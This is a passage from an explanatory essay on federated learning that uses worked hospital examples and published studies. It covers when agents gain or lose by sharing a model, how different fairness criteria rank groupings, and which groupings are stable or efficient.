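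The result requires both agents' records to be equally noisy. Suppose two hospitals have 10 records each and the same true mean, but their sampling variances are 20 and 5. Their errors are 2 and 0.5 when they train alone, and 0.625 each when they train together, so the hospital with the cleaner data loses by sharing even though their true means are the same.

### A third agent brings disagreement

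Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with three hospitals that hold 5, 5 and 25 records. If each hospital trains alone, the errors are 2, 2 and 0.4. If they share one model, the errors are 1.55, 1.55 and 0.41, so the two small hospitals gain and the large one loses slightly.

The large hospital would have gained from sharing with just one of the small ones, which would have lowered its error to 0.39. Adding the second reduces the noise in the shared estimate by 0.05 but increases the large hospital's mismatch by 0.07. In general, agent $j$ gains from belonging to a group exactly when

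$$\frac{n_j}{N}\left(N_{-j} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} n_i^2}{N_{-j}}\right) < \frac{\mu_e}{\sigma^2}$$

where $N_{-j}$ is the number of records that the other members hold. Here the left-hand side is 7.4 for each small hospital and 10.7 for the large one, and the threshold is 10.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if one member of a group would do better alone, so would every member with at least as many records. Any losers are therefore the largest members. This confirms what Zhang and colleagues inferred about size, at least for agents who cannot tell how typical they are.

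In this example, the small hospitals would do even better without the large one, with errors of 1.5 each. The large hospital loses by joining, so the full group is the wrong choice by any sensible standard, and there is no need to weigh its loss against the small hospitals' gains. Other groups do require weighing some members' losses against others' gains.

### One group, several verdicts

The figures below are calculated from Donahue and Kleinberg's formula for three hospitals with 1, 20 and 20 records. The first total counts every hospital equally, and the second multiplies each hospital's error by its number of records.

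| Arrangement | Errors (1, 20 and 20 records) | Total per agent | Total per record | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All train alone | 10, 0.5, 0.5 | 11 | 30 | 10 |
| All share one model | 1.67, 0.745, 0.745 | 3.16 | 31.46 | 1.67 |
| The small hospital pairs with a large one | 2.29, 0.481, 0.5 | 3.27 | 21.9 | 2.29 |
| The two large hospitals pair up | 10, 0.75, 0.75 | 11.5 | 40 | 10 |

Compared with training alone, the full group cuts total error by 71% when each agent counts equally but raises it by 5% when each record counts equally. Both figures come from the same three errors, so reporting only one could make federated learning look like a great success or a mild failure.

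Whether a large hospital should leave the full group also depends on which total is used, as it did for the hospitals that hold 2, 8 and 20 records. If one leaves, the total per agent rises from 3.16 to 3.27, while the total per record falls from 31.46 to 21.9.

### Patients or hospitals?

Donahue and Kleinberg tie the choice of weights to the unit society cares about. When the agents are hospitals and the records are patients, society presumably wants to minimise the errors patients experience, which favours weighting each record equally. When the agents are phones that predict their owners' next word, society may care about each owner equally, however much they type, which favours weighting each agent equally.

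In the example, the pair has the lowest total loss when losses are weighted by records, but the full group has the lowest when all agents count equally. Weighted by records, the small hospital counts for 5% as much as a large one. If it counted for more than 5.9%, the full group would have a lower total loss than separate training, and above 82% it would also beat the pair. The actual weight is so close to the first threshold that a second patient record at the small hospital, if it changed only the weights, would make a model shared by all three better overall than training alone.

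Weighting losses by number of records assumes that past records are a good guide to future use, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) doubt in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. For instance, whether a phone takes part in training depends on whether it is charging or connected to the internet, which has little to do with how much its owner will use the model. Similarly, a hospital might have only one record because it has just started collecting them, even if it treats as many patients as the others. Weighting by number of patients would then give every hospital the same weight, and the full group would come out best.

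Giving each hospital equal weight when judging a model is different from giving their data equal weight when building it. Suppose the three local averages had equal weight in the shared estimate, instead of 2%, 49% and 49%. By the same model's error formula for arbitrary weights, each hospital would then have an error of 1.89. This is worse for all three than the ordinary shared model, including the small hospital that the change should help, because a third of the estimate would come from a single patient.

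The right weights may depend on why an agent has few records. In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg contrast a hospital that lacks the resources to collect data with one that has made less effort. Similar errors for everyone seem a reasonable goal when resources are scarce, but when effort explains the difference, they would fail to reward the hospital that did the work. The natural benchmark in that case is an error inversely proportional to an agent's number of records, which is what agents get when they train alone.

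A shared model usually narrows the gap in error between agents. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, of any two members of a group, the member with more records always has the lower error, but the other's error is at most $2c + 1$ times as high, where $c$ is the largest member's record count divided by $\mu_e/\sigma^2$. For three hospitals with 1, 20 and 20 records, $c$ is 2 and the limit is 5. The actual ratio is 2.2, compared with 20 when the hospitals train alone. A small member can do worse than the proportional benchmark, as in the pair with 6 and 40 records, but they show that this happens only in groups where at least one agent would be better off alone.

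### Putting the worst-off agent first

Mohri and colleagues propose to avoid the choice of weights. Their method, *agnostic federated learning*, looks for the model with the lowest risk under the least favourable weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k E_k(w)$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. If all such weights are allowed, the least favourable choice puts all the weight on the agent with the highest risk, so the method minimises the worst agent's risk. A designer who knows more about future use can restrict the set of weights. In practice, the method must use empirical risks.

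Of the four arrangements in the table, this criterion selects the full group, where the highest error is 1.67. Adjusting the estimate itself could lower the highest error further. If the small hospital's average had a weight of 15% instead of 2%, its error would fall to 1.49, the lowest that any shared estimate can achieve for it, while the large hospitals' error would rise from 0.745 to 0.94. Under this criterion, that rise does not matter as long as the small hospital remains the worst off.

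The case for prioritising the worst-off agent is strongest when high losses are a sign of poor service, but some outcomes are hard to predict with any model. In an example adapted from Mohri and colleagues, every patient recovers at one hospital and half recover at another. With equal amounts of data, the usual shared model predicts a 75% chance of recovery for everyone. Measured by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, its loss is 0.29 at the first hospital and 0.84 at the second. The agnostic model lowers the highest loss by predicting 50%, which gives both hospitals a loss of 0.69.

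Mohri and colleagues present this as evidence against the usual model, because its worst loss stays 0.14 higher than the agnostic model's even with unlimited data. The example can also be read as evidence against the agnostic model. No model could get below a loss of 0.69 at the second hospital, where recovery is a coin toss. The usual model was only 0.14 above that minimum, but 0.29 above the first hospital's minimum of zero. Measured by the excess over the minimum, the first hospital was already worse served, and the agnostic model more than doubles its loss. Judging models by their worst loss therefore requires assuming that raw losses are comparable between agents, including the part that no model can remove.

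The guarantee for agnostic learning is also loose when agents have few records, because it depends on the number held by the smallest agent (*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, 2021). Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues warn in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) that the method generalises badly if the worst-off agent has too few records to represent its distribution.

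For example, the hospital with one record would have an empirical loss of zero if its estimate equalled its single patient's stay, while a large hospital's patients vary so much that its empirical loss is about 9.5 at best. The hospital with the highest empirical loss is therefore usually a large one. But if the single patient's stay is very unusual, the small hospital can have the highest empirical loss, and the method then pulls every hospital's estimate towards that one patient's stay. When local estimates are noisy, the worst-off agent can also change from round to round, which *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) identifies as a cause of unstable training.

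### Between the average and the worst case

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, consider the worst-case objective too rigid and propose a family of compromises, called $q$-fair federated learning:

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

With $q = 0$, this is the usual weighted average. Higher values of $q$ give more weight to agents with high losses, and a very high $q$ gives the worst-case rule. In their experiments, the method reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average without changing average accuracy. The baselines were other ways of training a shared model, so the result does not show whether any device would have done better training alone. More recently, *FedeRage* (2026) takes a similar approach. It optimises for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of a baseline, and changing that distance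 shifts the objective from average to worst-case performance.

Why use powers, of all functions? Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives them from conditions that any measure of overall harm should arguably meet. For example, the measure should rise if someone's risk rises, it should not depend on the agents' names, and agents whose risk is the same in two arrangements should not affect which one ranks higher. Together with conditions on scale and a preference for equality, these leave only the power means

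$$M_p = \Big(\sum_k p_k\, r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

where $r_k$ is agent $k$'s risk and the $p_k$ are its weights as before. Setting $p = q + 1$ gives the same ranking as $q$-fair learning. The axioms settle the form of the measure but leave both $p$ and the weights open.

We can use this family to choose between arrangements as well as models. With weights per agent, the full group does best in the example at every value of $q$. With weights per record, the full group already beats separate training at a $q$ of 0.1, but it beats the pair only when $q$ exceeds about 2.4.

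These figures use errors relative to each hospital's true mean. If we instead apply the powers to expected risk on fresh patients, which is always 10 higher, $q$ must exceed about 23 for the full group to beat the pair. Adding the same constant to every loss never changes the ranking of two sums, but it can change the ranking of two power means because it shrinks the relative differences between losses. A value of $q$ therefore has no fixed moral meaning, since setting it to 3 "for fairness" favors the full group when losses are measured as errors and the pair when they are measured as expected risk.

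A different compromise maximises the product of the agents' utilities, so relative changes in utility count rather than absolute ones. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* defines an agent's utility as a constant $M$ minus its loss. The paper first considers using the losses themselves, but minimising their product would reward inequality, because losses of 1/3 and 2/3 have a smaller product than two losses of 1/2. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) also maximises a product of utilities, to find a model that no group of agents has good reason to reject.

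Cousins objects that there is no neutral way to turn losses into utilities, and in the example the verdict does depend on the constant $M$. With weights per record, the product rule ranks the full group above separate training when $M = 20$ but below it when $M = 100$. There is no obvious choice of $M$ for losses without an upper limit, such as squared error. Cousins therefore aggregates the losses directly, and proves that this is not generally equivalent to maximising welfare with negative loss as utility. The two approaches coincide only for the plain average and the worst case.

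### Requiring that nobody loses

All these criteria compare one agent's losses with another's. A one-day error in predicted length of stay may be a nuisance at one hospital and dangerous at another, but the formulas count it equally unless the weights correct for the difference. The Pareto test avoids such comparisons because a change passes if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off.

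Moving from separate training to the pair passes this test. The small hospital's error falls from 10 to 2.29, its partner's falls from 0.5 to 0.481, and the other large hospital's stays the same. Moving from separate training to the full group fails because error rises by 0.245 at both large hospitals. Any smaller rise would also fail the test, however much the small hospital gained.

The test also favours the starting arrangement. Moving from the full group to the pair fails it too, because the small hospital's error would rise from 1.67 to 2.29. Neither arrangement is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the test rules out local training but does not rank the full group against the pair. It is most convincing where local training is the natural benchmark.

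We can learn a little more from the agents' rankings without comparing their losses. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) describes the *proportional veto core*, a voting criterion that researchers have extended to federated learning. Roughly, a given percentage of the agents can veto the same percentage of the alternatives. The example has five alternatives, because the small hospital can pair with either large one. The two large hospitals make up two-thirds of the agents, so they can block an arrangement if they both prefer at least a third of the alternatives to it. Both prefer three of the five to the full group: separate training and either pair that includes the small hospital. They can therefore block the full group, while no set of hospitals can block either of those pairs. Equal votes lead to the opposite verdict from equal weights because votes don't reflect how much more the small hospital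 has at stake.

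## What have measured comparisons with local training found?

Experiments with federated learning usually test the shared model on everyone's data at once, which can't show whether a particular agent would have done better alone. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, made this comparison for each agent when few others did. The agents were 80,000 Reddit users with 150 to 500 posts each, and the task was to predict the next word, as a phone keyboard does. They trained a shared neural network with 10 million parameters over 5,000 rounds, and a separate network from scratch on each user's own posts. They then tested both on the latest tenth of that user's posts.

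The plain shared model was less accurate than the local one for 7,377 users, or 9.22%. Two common safeguards, differential privacy and median aggregation, raised that share considerably. With differential privacy, the server limits the size of each user's update and adds random noise, so the model reveals little about any one person. With median aggregation, the server takes the median of the updates instead of their average, so a few malicious users cannot corrupt the model. Both safeguards limit the influence of unusual updates, including those from honest users whose writing is unusual.

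Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, divided unevenly among 100 simulated agents. The table shows how many agents did worse with the shared model than with a model trained alone, before and after each agent adapted the shared model to its own data.

| How the server combines updates | Reddit users worse off | After adaptation | CIFAR-10 agents worse off | After adaptation |
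|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.22% | 0.04% | 1 of 100 | 0 |
| Differential privacy | 21.16% | 1.85% | 11 of 100 | 0 |
| Median | 52.15% | 18.72% | 34 of 100 | 0 |

On the Reddit task, differential privacy lowered mean accuracy by only 1.42 percentage points but more than doubled the number of users who would have done better training alone.

In adaptation, an agent continues training the finished shared model on its own data, which it can do without anyone's permission. The simplest version is fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters or only those of the last layer. Yu and colleagues also tried two methods meant to preserve what the model had learned from others. The table appears to count each user's result from whichever technique worked best on the test data, which probably makes adaptation look slightly better than it is. Even so, adaptation removed nearly all the losses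 under plain averaging. It worked less well after median aggregation, perhaps because the median had excluded some users' updates so thoroughly that the shared model was a bad starting point for them.

The users who did better training alone tended to use few and simple words, but in sentences unlike anyone else's, such as "gucci gang" over and over. They had not written especially much, but a local model can learn such a pattern from very little text. These users resemble the hospital that did worse by sharing because its data were unusually clean.

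Yu and colleagues also retrained the plain shared model without the 7,377 losers. Mean accuracy stayed at about 20.0%, so their leaving would have had almost no effect on the others. This may not hold in a small consortium, where one agent may supply much of the data.

The percentages make the results for individual users look more certain than they are. A tenth of a user's posts is only 15 to 50 posts, so some users' results must be due to chance.

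### Lenders and hospitals, one by one

More recent studies have made the same comparison for organisations. In *FedIncome*, Amed, Sen and Banerjee (2026) simulated 50 lenders estimating applicants' incomes by dividing the loans of one American platform, LendingClub, by state. They trained models on loans from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on loans from 2018. The shared model explained a larger share of the variation in incomes ($R^2$) than local training did for 46 lenders, and a smaller share for the other four (8%).

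Small lenders gained most, with $R^2$ rising by an average of 0.152 for the 17 smallest, 0.068 for the 16 in the middle and 0.027 for the 17 largest. Four lenders did worse. Three of them, California, New York and Texas, had more than 25,000 training records each and lost between 0.015 and 0.043, as theory predicts for large agents. The fourth, Hawaii, had only about 1,600 records and lost the most, 0.079. Amed and colleagues could not identify the cause, but an obvious possibility is that its borrowers were unusual.

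The result also depends on whether lenders are weighted equally or by their training records, because the three large lenders that lost out are 6% of the lenders but hold about a quarter or more of the records. All the data came from one platform with one set of definitions, so real lenders would probably differ from one another more than these did.

In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) used records from 23 real hospitals to predict kidney injury after heart surgery. To build the shared model, they trained a separate model at each hospital and then another model to combine all the predictions, rather than averaging parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

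Local training beat the shared model at one hospital for predicting any kidney injury, at five for moderate or severe injury and at four for severe injury alone. These were generally the largest hospitals, and the advantage was small. Five of the 23 hospitals had too few cases to train a local model for even the most common outcome, so the two approaches could not be compared there. The shared model achieved an AUROC above 0.80 at three of these five. Their alternative was to have no model, so counting how many hospitals did better or worse with the shared model understates what they gained.

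A study of spine X-rays shows the same difference between small and large hospitals. In *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, FedAvg reduced the mean error in one angle from 16.49 to 6.93 degrees at a hospital with few images, but only from 5.87 to 5.05 degrees at a hospital with many.

Local training can also outperform the shared model on every participant's data. Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, used five intensive-care databases to predict whether a reduction in a patient's ventilator pressure would last. They trained local models, a shared model and a "pooled" model, which was trained on all the records in one place. The table gives each model's AUROC on each database's own test patients.

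| Database | Successful reductions | Local | Shared | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 35% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 46% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| UKA (Augsburg) | 40% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| HiRID (Bern) | 18% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| AUMC (Amsterdam) | 20% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The pooled model never beat the local models, which helps to explain why sharing failed. Even without the restrictions of federated training, the other databases' records added nothing by this measure. The shared model scored another 0.01 to 0.05 below the pooled one, which suggests that the training procedure accounted for part of its shortfall. That procedure collected decision trees grown at each site. A better one might have matched the pooled model, but it would probably have had to outperform pooling to make joining worthwhile.

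The rule that compares heterogeneity with noise plausibly explains why sharing helped most of the hospitals in Cao and colleagues' study but none of the intensive-care databases. Cao and colleagues had an average of about 1,900 training cases per hospital and 426 predictors, and all the hospitals performed the same kind of surgery. The intensive-care databases held between 9,000 and 127,000 usable episodes each, came from four countries and recorded their patients very differently. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Augsburg did better alone even though its episodes came from only 1,783 patients.

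### When another site's data do harm

In two of the five databases, pooling lowered the AUROC by 0.01, too little to prove much. *The Data Addition Dilemma (2024)* provides stronger evidence that pooling can make predictions worse. It used data from 12 hospitals to predict deaths with three types of model. Adding other hospitals' records improved the predictions in some cases and worsened them in others. These experiments combined raw records, so federated training cannot have caused the worse predictions.

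This can happen when combining data creates a misleading pattern. Suppose most of the X-rays from one hospital show sick patients and most of those from another show healthy ones. A model trained on both can learn to recognise the hospital from the look of the image and predict illness accordingly. This works well on the combined X-rays but doesn't help tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. *When More is Less (2023)* attributes losses from added hospital data to such spurious correlations. To detect them, it measures accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each of two hospitals and reports the lowest of the four figures, since overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy for one group is low.

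The length of training can also determine which sites benefit. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, three sites trained a shared model to find lesions in brain scans. Extra rounds improved the model at some sites and made it worse at others, so the choice of 50 rounds was a compromise.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, isolated the effect of mismatch with an experiment on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. They took the two writers with the most samples, 1,047 together, and built training sets of fixed sizes, from 10 to 450 characters. For each size, they varied the first writer's share from 0% to 100% and repeated every training run 100 times.

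At every training-set size, the first writer's loss fell steadily as their own share rose. Larger training sets with the same shares lowered both writers' losses. Procaccia and colleagues ran a similar test on predicting the next character of text in the lines of Hamlet and Iago, and also concluded that who supplies the data matters as well as how much there is.

The experiment measures only how much mismatched data raises error, so it doesn't yet show that the writer should train alone. It holds the total number of samples fixed, so each sample from the second writer replaces one from the first, whereas an agent that joins a federation keeps all its own records. In the hospital example, if a hospital has 20 records and swaps half of them for another hospital's, its error doubles from 0.5 to 1. But if it has 10 records and adds 10 from the other hospital, its error is 1 before and after.

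### Does a pretrained model make joining less attractive?

Yu and colleagues, Amed and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all trained their local models from scratch. Agents who work with language or images can often start from a strong public model instead, which improves their outside option. In the Reddit results, nearly all users did better by adapting the federated model than by training from scratch. An equally good public model would have let them do the same without joining the federation.

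In the hospital example, three hospitals with 5 records each had errors of 2 alone and 1.33 together. Suppose a public model now supplies the true overall mean length of stay, around which the hospitals' own means vary. If each hospital mixes this figure with its own average in the best proportion, its error falls to 0.67. If the three instead use the figure to improve their one shared estimate, their error falls only to 0.89, so they now do better training alone.

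This is an extreme case, because a perfectly accurate public figure leaves the hospitals nothing to learn from one another. Real pretrained models are less accurate than this on specialised tasks, so the agents may still need each other's data. The calculation shows that a pretrained start *can* make local training win more often, but not how often it does in practice.

*Federate the Router (2026)* found that shared routers outperformed locally trained ones. Routers are small models that decide which of several language models should answer a query. On a measure that combines accuracy and cost, one type of shared router averaged 0.75 on each agent's own test queries, while its local counterpart averaged 0.64. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across agents. But the agents trained only the router, not the language models, so the result does not show whether sharing would also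 help with fine-tuning.

### Averages that hide losers

The number of losers shows whether sharing is individually rational, while the average gain is about the total, usually with every agent weighted equally.

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, report gains and losses from federated learning at 21 Brazilian hospitals. With a small neural network, it raised AUROC by 0.060 on average, the largest average gain of the three types of model they tried. The same network produced the largest loss, 0.088 at one hospital, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Most hospitals had too little data to tell whether federated learning helped or harmed. The largest gain at any one hospital, 0.368 with a different type of model, was at a hospital with 86 patients and was measured on only about 17 of them, because the researchers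 set aside a fifth of each hospital's data for testing.

Other studies report only the average gain. In *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026) divided a diabetes dataset among simulated clinics and found an average gain in AUROC that grew from 0.041 with three clinics to 0.097 with 50. This is good evidence about the total gain, but it doesn't show how many clinics, if any, would have done better training alone.

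Reviews can also obscure which participants do worse under federated learning. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,149 comparisons from 160 health studies. Federated and similar methods beat local training in 83% of the accuracy comparisons. The review counts comparisons rather than hospitals, and one study can contribute dozens by testing several models on the same few hospitals, so the other 17% can't be read as the share of hospitals that lose.

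### Local models that nobody tuned

An agent that trains alone can choose a model that suits its own data, but many experiments don't allow this choice. In *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy (2026)*, five sites predict heart disease, and the shared model is competitive with local training or better at four of them. The local models had the same architecture and training settings as the shared one. Settings that suit the combined data may work poorly at a small site, where a simpler model or a shorter training run might do better. "Competitive" also covers small losses, so fewer than four sites may have strictly gained.

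The choice of model can matter more than the choice between training together and apart. Wichmann and colleagues found an average gain of 0.060 with the neural network but only 0.002 with logistic regression, a much simpler method. They say they did not explore the settings extensively. The more complex model gained more from sharing, as in the theory for linear regression. A hospital deciding whether to join should compare the shared network with the best model it could train alone, which might well be a logistic regression.

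Training time is another example. When Amed and colleagues trained their pooled model for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, its $R^2$ rose from 0.619 to 0.641. That increase of 0.022 is nearly as large as the largest lenders' average gain from sharing, which was 0.027. With slightly more careful training of the local models, several more large lenders could plausibly have done better alone than by sharing.

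### Test sets pooled across sites

Local models look worst when researchers test them on other agents' data. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compares models from two surgical centres, Gainesville and Jacksonville. When predicting before an operation whether a patient would have a long stay in intensive care, Jacksonville's own model had an AUROC of 0.89 on its own patients and 0.79 on Gainesville's. The shared model scored 0.87 on Jacksonville's patients and 0.90 on Gainesville's. The shared model has the higher average across both centres, 0.885 against 0.84, but Jacksonville's own model was better for the patients Jacksonville treats.

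*FedAvg for HAR (2026)*, a study of recognising people's activities, found an even larger contrast. Models adapted to individual agents had an accuracy of between 0.55 and 0.7 on a test set drawn from everyone, well below the shared model's 0.81. On the agents' own data, the same adapted models scored above 0.8. *FedRS-Bench (2025)* appears to rely on the less relevant of these two tests. It measures the local models of 135 holders of satellite and aerial images on common test sets, finds them generally weak and concludes that federated learning is necessary. The weak scores show that the local models would not serve everyone, but each agent only needs a model that works on its own data.

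A common test set is appropriate for measuring how well a model would serve newcomers. Cao and colleagues tested their model at four hospitals that had contributed no training data, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.865 for any kidney injury. The members' individual gains and their total do not include this benefit to outsiders.

Pooling the test data can also distort the score. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 for their pooled model and 0.74 for the shared one, but the 0.81 is calculated on all the test patients together, while the 0.74 is an average over the five databases. Averaged the same way, the pooled model scores 0.77, the same as the local models, and its lead over the shared model falls from 0.07 to 0.03.

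The pooled AUROC is higher because it includes comparisons between patients from different databases. Pressure reductions succeeded 46% of the time in Boston and 18% in Bern, so a model can rank many of these pairs correctly just by telling the two places apart. This does not help a doctor in either city. Pooled accuracy measures a total, weighted by each agent's share of the test records, but pooled AUROC is not a weighted sum of the agents' results.

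## Would smaller groups or tailored models do better, and would agents choose them?

Most of these comparisons gave each agent a choice between a model shared by everyone and a model of its own. Agents can also split into smaller groups, each with its own shared model. In a *hedonic game*, agents sort themselves into groups, and each cares only about who else is in its own group. Donahue and Kleinberg's *Model-sharing Games* analyses federated learning as a hedonic game in which every agent tries to minimise its expected error. As in their model, the agents' records are fixed here and cost nothing to contribute.

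Whether a grouping lasts depends on which moves the agents can make. A grouping is *core stable* if no set of agents could form a new group that lowers the error of every one of them. It is *individually stable* if no single agent could lower its error by training alone or by moving to another group that would accept it. A group accepts a newcomer if this raises no current member's error. An agent can leave its group without the other members' consent, even if their errors rise as a result.

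The table gives the total error for each way of grouping the same three hospitals, which have 5, 5 and 25 records. Each hospital's error is multiplied by its number of records before being added to the total.

| Grouping | Total error |
|---|---|
| All three train alone | 30 |
| The large hospital shares a model with one small one | 28.3 |
| All three share a model | 25.7 |
| The two small ones share a model, and the large one trains alone | 25 |

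If the large hospital leaves the full group, the total falls from 25.7 to 25, and all three hospitals have lower errors. The large hospital would most like one small partner, but either small hospital would leave it to join the other small one. The grouping with the lowest total is also the only stable one under both definitions of stability.

### Why a newcomer's interest matches the total

Donahue and Kleinberg prove in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* that an agent training alone gains by joining a group exactly when the move lowers total error, weighted by each agent's number of records. This is surprising because the agent considers only its own error and ignores its effect on those already in the group.

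The proof is short if every record is equally noisy, with variance $\mu_e$, and we know the hospitals' true means. Suppose a group $Q$ holds $n_Q$ records and hospital $j$ holds $n_j$. Let $d$ be the distance between hospital $j$'s true mean and the record-weighted average of the group's true means.

Alone, the hospital has an error of $\mu_e/n_j$. If it joins, the noise falls to $\mu_e/(n_Q+n_j)$. The shared estimate then centres on a point between the two means, which lies $n_Q d/(n_Q+n_j)$ from the hospital's own. The hospital is no worse off if

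$$\frac{\mu_e}{n_Q+n_j} + \left(\frac{n_Q\, d}{n_Q+n_j}\right)^2 \le \frac{\mu_e}{n_j}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{n_Q\, n_j\, d^2}{n_Q+n_j} \le \mu_e$$

Now consider the total. Noise adds $\mu_e$ for each separate model, however many records went into it, so going from two models to one saves $\mu_e$. Against this, mismatch increases for both sides. The centre of the group's estimate moves by $n_j d/(n_Q+n_j)$, which adds the square of that distance for each of the group's $n_Q$ records. The hospital's own $n_j$ records each add the square of $n_Q d/(n_Q+n_j)$. The sum simplifies:

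$$n_Q\left(\frac{n_j\, d}{n_Q+n_j}\right)^2 + n_j\left(\frac{n_Q\, d}{n_Q+n_j}\right)^2 = \frac{n_Q\, n_j\, d^2}{n_Q+n_j}$$

The total does not rise if this quantity is at most $\mu_e$, which is also the hospital's own condition for joining. With $\mu_e = 10$, a hospital with 10 records should join a group with 40 if their means are 1 day apart, because the quantity is then 8. If the means are 2 days apart, the quantity is 32 and the hospital should stay out.

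In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, the hospitals do not know $d$. But both conditions depend on $d$ only through $d^2$, so they still match when $d^2$ is replaced with its expected value.

The algebra also gives the newcomer's share of the change in the total, $n_Q/(n_Q+n_j)$, with the rest going to the existing members together. This externality always has the same sign as the newcomer's own gain or loss. If the hospital with 25 records joined the two small ones, the total would rise by 0.71, and the hospital would bear only 29% of that increase, which is still enough to keep it out.

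A move that lowers the group's total can still hurt a single member. If the large hospital already has one small partner and the second small hospital joins, the total falls from 28.3 to 25.7, but the large hospital's error rises slightly, so it would refuse the newcomer if it could.

The match between self-interest and efficiency breaks down if one changes the setting:

- **Other weights.** With 2, 8 and 20 records, the largest hospital gains by leaving the full group, but the total rises if every hospital counts equally.
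- **Known differences in noise.** A hospital with unusually clean data can lose by sharing even if the total falls, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with the same true mean.
- **Moves between groups.** The proof covers only agents who join from training alone or leave to do so. An agent that switches groups also affects the members it leaves behind.
- **Costly data.** An agent that pays for its records compares its lower error with that cost, which does not appear in either condition.

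### Finding the best grouping

Ten hospitals can form groups in 115,975 ways, and checking every grouping soon becomes impractical as more join. Donahue and Kleinberg give a much faster way to find the grouping with the lowest total error, weighted by records. Their method starts with everyone training alone, then builds one group by adding agents from smallest to largest. It stops at the first agent that would have a higher error in the group than alone. That agent and all larger ones train alone.

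Suppose six hospitals have 2, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 40 records, with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before. The group starts with the smallest hospital.

| Next hospital | Error alone | Error if it joins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 records | 2.00 | 1.59 | Joins |
| 8 records | 1.25 | 1.01 | Joins |
| 12 records | 0.83 | 0.81 | Joins |
| 20 records | 0.50 | 0.65 | Stays out |

The four smallest hospitals share a model, and the other two train alone. The total is 48.2, compared with 60 if all six train alone and 71.3 if all six share a model. The hospital with 12 records joins, even though the threshold for hospitals of equal size is 10, because its partners are smaller.

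To prove that the method always finds the lowest total, Donahue and Kleinberg start from an arbitrary grouping and turn it into the one the method produces, without raising the total at any step. They first release any hospitals that would do better alone, which lowers the total, as shown above. They then merge the remaining groups, releasing the largest members where necessary. If a group contains a large hospital while a smaller one trains alone, swapping the two also lowers the total. Finally, they add any hospital that would gain by joining and release any that would gain by leaving.

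Apart from ties, the best grouping therefore never contains two separate groups with several members each. Two groups did far better than one in the earlier example of 100 hospitals in two equal halves, but forming those groups requires knowing which hospitals have similar patients. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, a hospital knows the others' sizes but not which of them have similar patients, so it has no basis for choosing one half over the other.

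### When agents choose a slightly worse grouping

The best grouping is not always stable, as Donahue and Kleinberg show with three agents who hold 1, 8 and 15 records. The totals again weight each agent's error by its number of records.

| Grouping | Error with 1 record | Error with 8 records | Error with 15 records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 10 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 30 |
| 8 and 15 together | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 30.435 |
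| All together | 1.84 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.917 |
| 1 and 15 together | 2.38 | 1.25 | 0.633 | 21.875 |
| 1 and 8 together | 2.69 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.778 |

The method pairs the agents with 1 and 8 records, which gives the lowest total error, 21.778. But the smallest agent would rather pair with the largest, because its error would fall from 2.69 to 2.38. The largest agent accepts, because one more record lowers its error from 0.667 to 0.633. The agent with 8 records loses its partner, and its error rises from 1.136 to 1.25. Weighted by records, that increase is 0.91, slightly more than the other two agents' combined decrease of 0.82.

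The abandoned agent cannot improve its position by joining the other two, because its error would then be 1.253, slightly worse than training alone. The resulting grouping is the only individually stable one, and its total of 21.875 is 0.45% above the lowest possible.

The loss is larger if all agents count equally. The full group is then the best arrangement, with a total of 3.76, but two of its three agents would leave to train alone. Voluntary participation therefore leads to the stable grouping, whose total of 4.27 is 13% higher.

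In some cases, stability and efficiency do not conflict. If every agent has at most $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ records (10 in the running example), the full group is core stable and has the lowest total error, weighted by records. If every agent has at least that many, every stable grouping has the lowest total error. Conflicts can arise only when some agents are below the threshold and others above it, or when all are below it but settle into a stable grouping other than the full group.

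### Why a stable grouping cannot be arbitrarily bad

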